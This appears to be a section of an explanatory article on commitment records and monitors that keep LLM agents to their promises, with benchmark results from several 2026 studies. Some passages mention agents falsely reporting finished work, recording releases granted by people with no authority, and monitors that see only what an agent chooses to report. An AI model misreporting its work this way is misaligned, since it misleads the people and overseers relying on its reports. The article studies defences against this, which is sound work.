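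Tools probably mattered more to adoption than expressive power. More than 150 organizations support A2A, even though its tasks can't represent the rental contract or even a deadline. A2A came with ready-made libraries, so a developer can publish a working agent with a few dozen lines of code. With a commitment protocol, somebody first has to define how every message affects what the parties owe, and all the parties have to accept those definitions.

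That last requirement is hard to meet because the same message can mean different things in different trades. Singh points out that a merchant's price quote is usually an offer to sell, while a broker's quote for a stock may only be information. Companies would have to settle such questions before their agents could rely on each other's promises. A general task protocol lets them postpone this and leaves the meaning of the promise in the text of the conversation.

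According to Singh, a program can convert a set of commitment rules into an ordinary state machine, which agents can follow without being able to reason about commitments. The state machine may be too large to write by hand and is less flexible than the original rules, but it often covers more situations than a hand-written protocol. Developers could use this method to add promises with deadlines to protocols they already run, as long as the companies on both sides agree on what each message commits them to.

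## Do commitment records and monitors keep agents to their word?

The clinic and the other party can each keep a commitment record without waiting for A2A or MCP to add fields for promises. The record is an entry stored outside the agent's conversation that lists the debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent and current status. Events such as messages, payments and deliveries change the status. The agent, or a separate program called a monitor, consults the record.

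How much a commitment record helps depends on who checks it and when. A monitor at the clinic can detect that the courier has missed its deadline, but it can't stop the courier from taking another job. The courier's own software might prevent that by checking the record at noon, before accepting the job.

### Finding violations with a database query

Companies already store many of the events that matter, such as orders and shipments. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, designed a language that turns the definition of a commitment into queries on such a database. Their main example is the promise of the merchant described earlier, who quotes a price and must ship after the customer orders and pays. In simplified notation:

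- Create: Quote
- Detach: Order and Payment before Quote + 10 days, where payment ≥ 0.9 × unit price × quantity
- Discharge: Shipment before Payment + 5 days

The query for violations follows from these three lines:

violated = (create and detach) except discharge

The database matches each quote with the orders and payments that refer to it and keeps those that meet the conditions. It then removes every order that the merchant shipped in time. Each remaining order counts as violated once its five days have passed. On 14 March, the results might be:

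| Order | Quote | Payment | Shipment | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | 8 March | 11 March | Discharged |
| 2 | 1 March | 8 March | None | Violated |
| 3 | 5 March | 12 March | None | Detached |

Cupid works out a commitment's status from the events each time instead of storing it. An agent therefore can't hide a missed shipment by changing the status to "done" and would have to record a shipment that never happened.

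Two design mistakes can keep violations from ever appearing in the query results. The first is recording payments without an order number. The database then can't match payments to orders, so the queries for detached commitments and for violations always return empty lists. The second is setting a deadline that depends on an event that may never happen, such as "five days after the customer's inspection". Chopra and Singh give rules for writing definitions that avoid both mistakes. Without these rules, an empty list of violations could mean either that the merchant kept its promises or that the query can't find broken ones.

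The published version also omits cancellation and release, which Chopra and Singh consider easy to add. Without them, a courier that the clinic released at noon would appear as a violator after 15:00.

### Watching events as they arrive

A query gives an answer only when somebody runs it. The monitor that Chesani and colleagues built instead updates its commitments whenever an event arrives. One of their examples is a house rule that whoever promises to make dinner must have it ready within two hours. John promises Mike at hour 32, so dinner must be ready by hour 34. In plain language, the rule for missed deadlines is:

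If a commitment is still active when any event occurs after its deadline, it becomes violated.

A debtor that has silently given up may produce no events. If nothing else happens in the house until hour 40, the monitor will not register the missed dinner until then. In the researchers' car-rental example, the customer reports a breakdown on day 13, and the agency must replace the car by day 15. The next recorded event after that deadline is the new car's arrival on day 18, so the monitor might not register the missed deadline until then. Chesani and colleagues suggest adding an artificial event, called an alarm, just after each deadline.

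Their monitor was fast enough for ordinary business. On a laptop of the time, it processed 6,000 events from 200 rental customers in under five minutes, and the slowest event took about 0.3 seconds. With 20,000 cars in the database instead of 200, the slowest took about 2.5 seconds. Having up to 50 times as many contract clauses made no significant difference. Processing slowed as events accumulated, because the monitor never discarded old ones.

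Both systems would notify the clinic about the missing kits only after 15:00, unless the courier had also promised to report by 12:30.

### A record for agents that delegate

A newer system covers the whole period from proposal to delivery. It comes from Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, and is meant for teams of language-model agents with no central controller. When one agent delegates work to another, the record identifies both agents and states the requested result, the condition that activates the work, the criterion for completion, the deadline, the permissions and the budget. It also has a version number and one of nine statuses:

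| Status | Meaning | Nearest state in the eight-state life cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The creditor has proposed the work | Null |
| Agreed | The debtor has accepted | Conditional |
| Detached | The activation condition holds | Detached |
| Executing | The debtor has reported that it has started | Detached |
| Discharged | The creditor has verified the result | Satisfied |
| Violated | The creditor has verified a failure or a breach of the terms | Violated |
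| Cancelled | The creditor has ended the commitment early | Terminated |
| Released | The creditor has freed the debtor without recording a violation | Terminated |
| Expired | Time ran out before anyone resolved the matter | Expired or violated |

Both "cancelled" and "released" describe acts of the creditor. A debtor that wants to withdraw has no status for doing so and can only notify the creditor.

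The agents use standard messages to propose work, accept or decline it, ask questions, report changes, submit evidence and revise the terms. Suppose the courier needs a warehouse to pack the clinic's kits:

1. The clinic proposes version 1 of the delivery, and the courier accepts. The clinic confirms at 10:00, and the commitment becomes detached.
2. The courier asks warehouse A to pack 40 kits by 11:30 and send a scanned packing list as evidence. Warehouse A accepts, and the record links this commitment to the delivery it supports.
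3. At 11:30 warehouse A reports that it has packed only 25 kits. The courier verifies this, marks the warehouse's commitment as violated and closes it.
4. The courier still owes the clinic 40 kits, so it asks warehouse B, which can have them ready by 14:30.
5. The courier tells the clinic about the delay and proposes version 2, with delivery at 15:30. Version 1 stays in force until the clinic agrees, which it does.
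6. The courier delivers and submits a delivery scan. The clinic checks the scan against the completion criterion and marks the commitment as discharged.

A courier's claim that it has delivered does not close a record by itself, so neither would the false reports of finished work described earlier. The courier also remains responsible to the clinic throughout, even though the failure was the warehouse's.

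The rules are less clear if warehouse A says nothing. The courier is supposed to monitor the work and ask. If it doesn't, the record may become "expired" when the deadline passes, because "violated" requires the courier to verify the failure. A silently abandoned commitment could then have the same status as a proposal that nobody answered. Designers should give the two cases different statuses.

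### What did the record improve?

Nguyen and colleagues tested teams of sixteen agents on simulated office work. They divided the tools among the agents so no agent could finish a task alone, and compared their commitment record with ten alternatives, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and AgentVerse. On the benchmark Claw-Eval, teams using the small model Qwen3-4B scored 63.0 with the commitment record, 18.7 points above the best alternative. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, the score was 72.8 and the lead was 6.3 points. On a second set of office tasks, the lead was 1.9 points with Qwen3-4B and 7.5 points with GPT-5.4.

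The researchers also calculated a responsibility score, the average of four percentages. With GPT-5.4, the agents reported 100% of the failures they encountered and changed their actions after 99.0% of them. Those changes solved or bypassed the problem 67.0% of the time, and the agents completed 65.4% of the work. Their score was 82.8, which is 10.2 points above the best alternative.

The failures this score counts are problems such as tool errors, command timeouts and out-of-stock items. An agent that forgot a promise would trigger none of these signals, so the score does not measure how many promises the agents kept. Nguyen and colleagues also report that methods with higher responsibility scores had higher task scores, but this is partly because completed work counts towards both.

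They then removed one part of the mechanism at a time, using GPT-5.4 on Claw-Eval:

| Version | Task score | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Full mechanism | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| No commitment statuses | 56.6 | 47.8 |
| No explicit duties for the creditor | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| No explicit duties for the debtor | 50.4 | 65.0 |
| No links between supporting commitments | 60.8 | 68.9 |
| No standard messages | 46.7 | 69.3 |
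| Task goes first to the most relevant agent instead of all sixteen | 61.5 | 73.9 |

Removing the statuses reduced the responsibility score most, so tracking the state of each commitment probably helped agents recover from failures. But the change in the last row, which has little to do with commitment records, lowered the task score by 11.3 points on its own, putting the mechanism below AgentVerse's 66.5. Part of the mechanism's lead therefore came from giving every agent the task at the start.

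### Remembering what is still to be done

Other researchers have built records for a single agent that must remember to act later, and tested them on PM-Bench, the simulated week of postponed tasks described earlier. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, store each task as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). The language model reads new messages and proposes entries or changes. Ordinary code then applies the changes, checks the clock and selects the entries that might be due. The model makes the final choice.

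With this store, DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9%, up from 67.7% without one. Its misses fell from four to none on the seven tasks from an earlier day, and from five to two on the nine tasks that later messages had changed or cancelled. Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a phone, rose from 4.2% to 66.2% but still missed seven of the nine changed tasks. A record can therefore keep a weak model from dropping tasks without making it act on later changes to them.

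Zhao and Wu conclude that their small models surpassed the best earlier result, but the 65.1% they use for comparison is an average across eight models. The best earlier result was GPT-5.4's 79.1%. The store's lead over that score is about 4 points, and the small models fell far short of it.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes Pro-Memory, a system that links each pending task to the messages that support it. The model then decides whether to act, wait, look for more information, treat the task as satisfied or treat it as withdrawn. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent performed 57 of 81 tasks on time instead of 35, and false alarms fell from 18 to 8. In one case, after a message cancelled a scheduled call to an insurance desk, Pro-Memory dropped the call, but an ordinary memory system later proposed making it.

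Pro-Memory scored an average of 73.2% over five models, compared with 69.5% for the best rival and 47.9% for agents with no memory system. In some of these runs, Pro-Memory received feedback from the evaluator after each simulated day, which the rivals did not receive. In repeated tests of three models without that feedback, Pro-Memory led the best rival by only about 2 points.

Scores fell surprisingly little, by about 2 points, when the researchers discarded the store's pending tasks at every new event. The store's limits did not restrict the agent's own context, so the agent may still have been able to read the original instructions there. If so, we can learn little from the test about promises that compaction has removed.

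Pro-Memory also removes a one-time task as soon as the agent issues the action, although Bei and colleagues note that issuing an action doesn't prove the goal was achieved. If the courier asks a driver to deliver the kits and the driver never reads the message, the task is removed from the store while the clinic is still waiting. For a promise, the entry should stay open until there is evidence that the kits arrived.

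### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

Earlier experiments suggest that compaction can remove a promise from the agent's text, so another approach is to check each summary before using it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent continue with its full history while a second process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If not, the software repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

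In tests with two openly available models, this method raised the share of programming tasks solved by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction, and the share of web searches solved by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The agents also finished 11% to 40% sooner because they did not have to stop while the summary was being written. Most of that time saving remained when the judge was removed and the parallel process kept, but accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary compaction, which shows that the gain in accuracy came from the judge.

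About 90% of the observed compaction failures were omissions, which is how a promise would usually be lost. But Slipstream detects an omission only if the agent needs the missing fact within the few steps it takes during compaction, which averaged 3.7 on programming tasks and 2.1 on web searches. On programming tasks, about 12% of the errors first affected the agent's behavior after those steps, too late for Slipstream to correct them.

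The judge could easily miss the omission of the courier's promise. If the courier spends the few steps after 11:30 filling in forms for other customers, none of those steps depends on the clinic, so the judge would have no basis for rejecting a summary that leaves out the promise. With a separate commitment record, the software could check more directly by comparing the summary with the list of live commitments, or it could simply display that list after every compaction.

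### Where records and monitors fail

A commitment record only helps if the promise is entered in it. Nguyen's mechanism creates a record when one agent formally proposes work to another, but an agent can also make an informal promise in conversation. Pro-Memory requires every new task to cite a message or event that the agent has received. If the agent volunteers "I'll call you tomorrow", the promise is in its own outgoing message, so Pro-Memory might not record it. The PM-Bench tests don't measure how often this happens, because they use instructions given to the agent, not promises it makes. Software could scan outgoing replies for promises, much as Tang and colleagues' checker scans them for impossible promises.

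An entry can also be false. When Wei and colleagues let assistants keep their own ledgers, some of the assistants recorded releases by people who had no authority to grant them. Requiring evidence helps, but it gives power to whoever judges the evidence. Under Nguyen's rules the creditor judges it, so a clinic that wanted to avoid paying could refuse to verify a delivery that had arrived. Both parties should therefore keep the evidence, and a contract between strangers may need a third party to settle disputes.

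A monitor must also be able to see the result. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, worked in the video game Minecraft, where software can inspect every object. In one task, the first agent promises to hand over planks, and the second promises to make a crafting table once it has them:

C(first agent, second agent, true, second agent receives planks)

C(second agent, first agent, second agent receives planks, table reaches the chest)

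The software verifies each step by reading the agents' inventories and the contents of the chest. It stores the handover as an event, so the evidence remains after the second agent has used the planks. It also checks separately whether the agents formed a commitment, fulfilled it and completed the original task, because two agents can fulfill the wrong agreement. Outside a game, the clinic would need a scanner at its door or a staff member to count the kits, because a monitor that relied on the courier's messages would record only what the courier chose to report.

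Most of the extra computation comes from interpreting language. Chesani and colleagues' monitor used no language model and handled most events in a fraction of a second. Zhao and Wu's store increased DeepSeek-Chat's running time for the simulated week from 1.3 to 16.4 minutes and used at least 2.5 times as much text. Structured messages can reduce this computation. In the Minecraft tests, small models took 68.2% less time to agree on their commitments when they used a compact notation instead of ordinary sentences, and they completed as many tasks.

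Finally, an agent may have an accurate record and not act on it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, often didn't act on valid releases in its ledger. Software that blocks conflicting actions could prevent this, but the systems described here mostly inform the agent or its partners and let them decide what to do. The agents also had little reason to break a promise in these tests. Those in Nguyen's teams and in Minecraft shared a goal with their partners, and PM-Bench included no offers of better-paid work. The results are therefore evidence that records help agents that forget or need to coordinate. They are not evidence that records would stop a courier that remembers the clinic job but prefers the other one.
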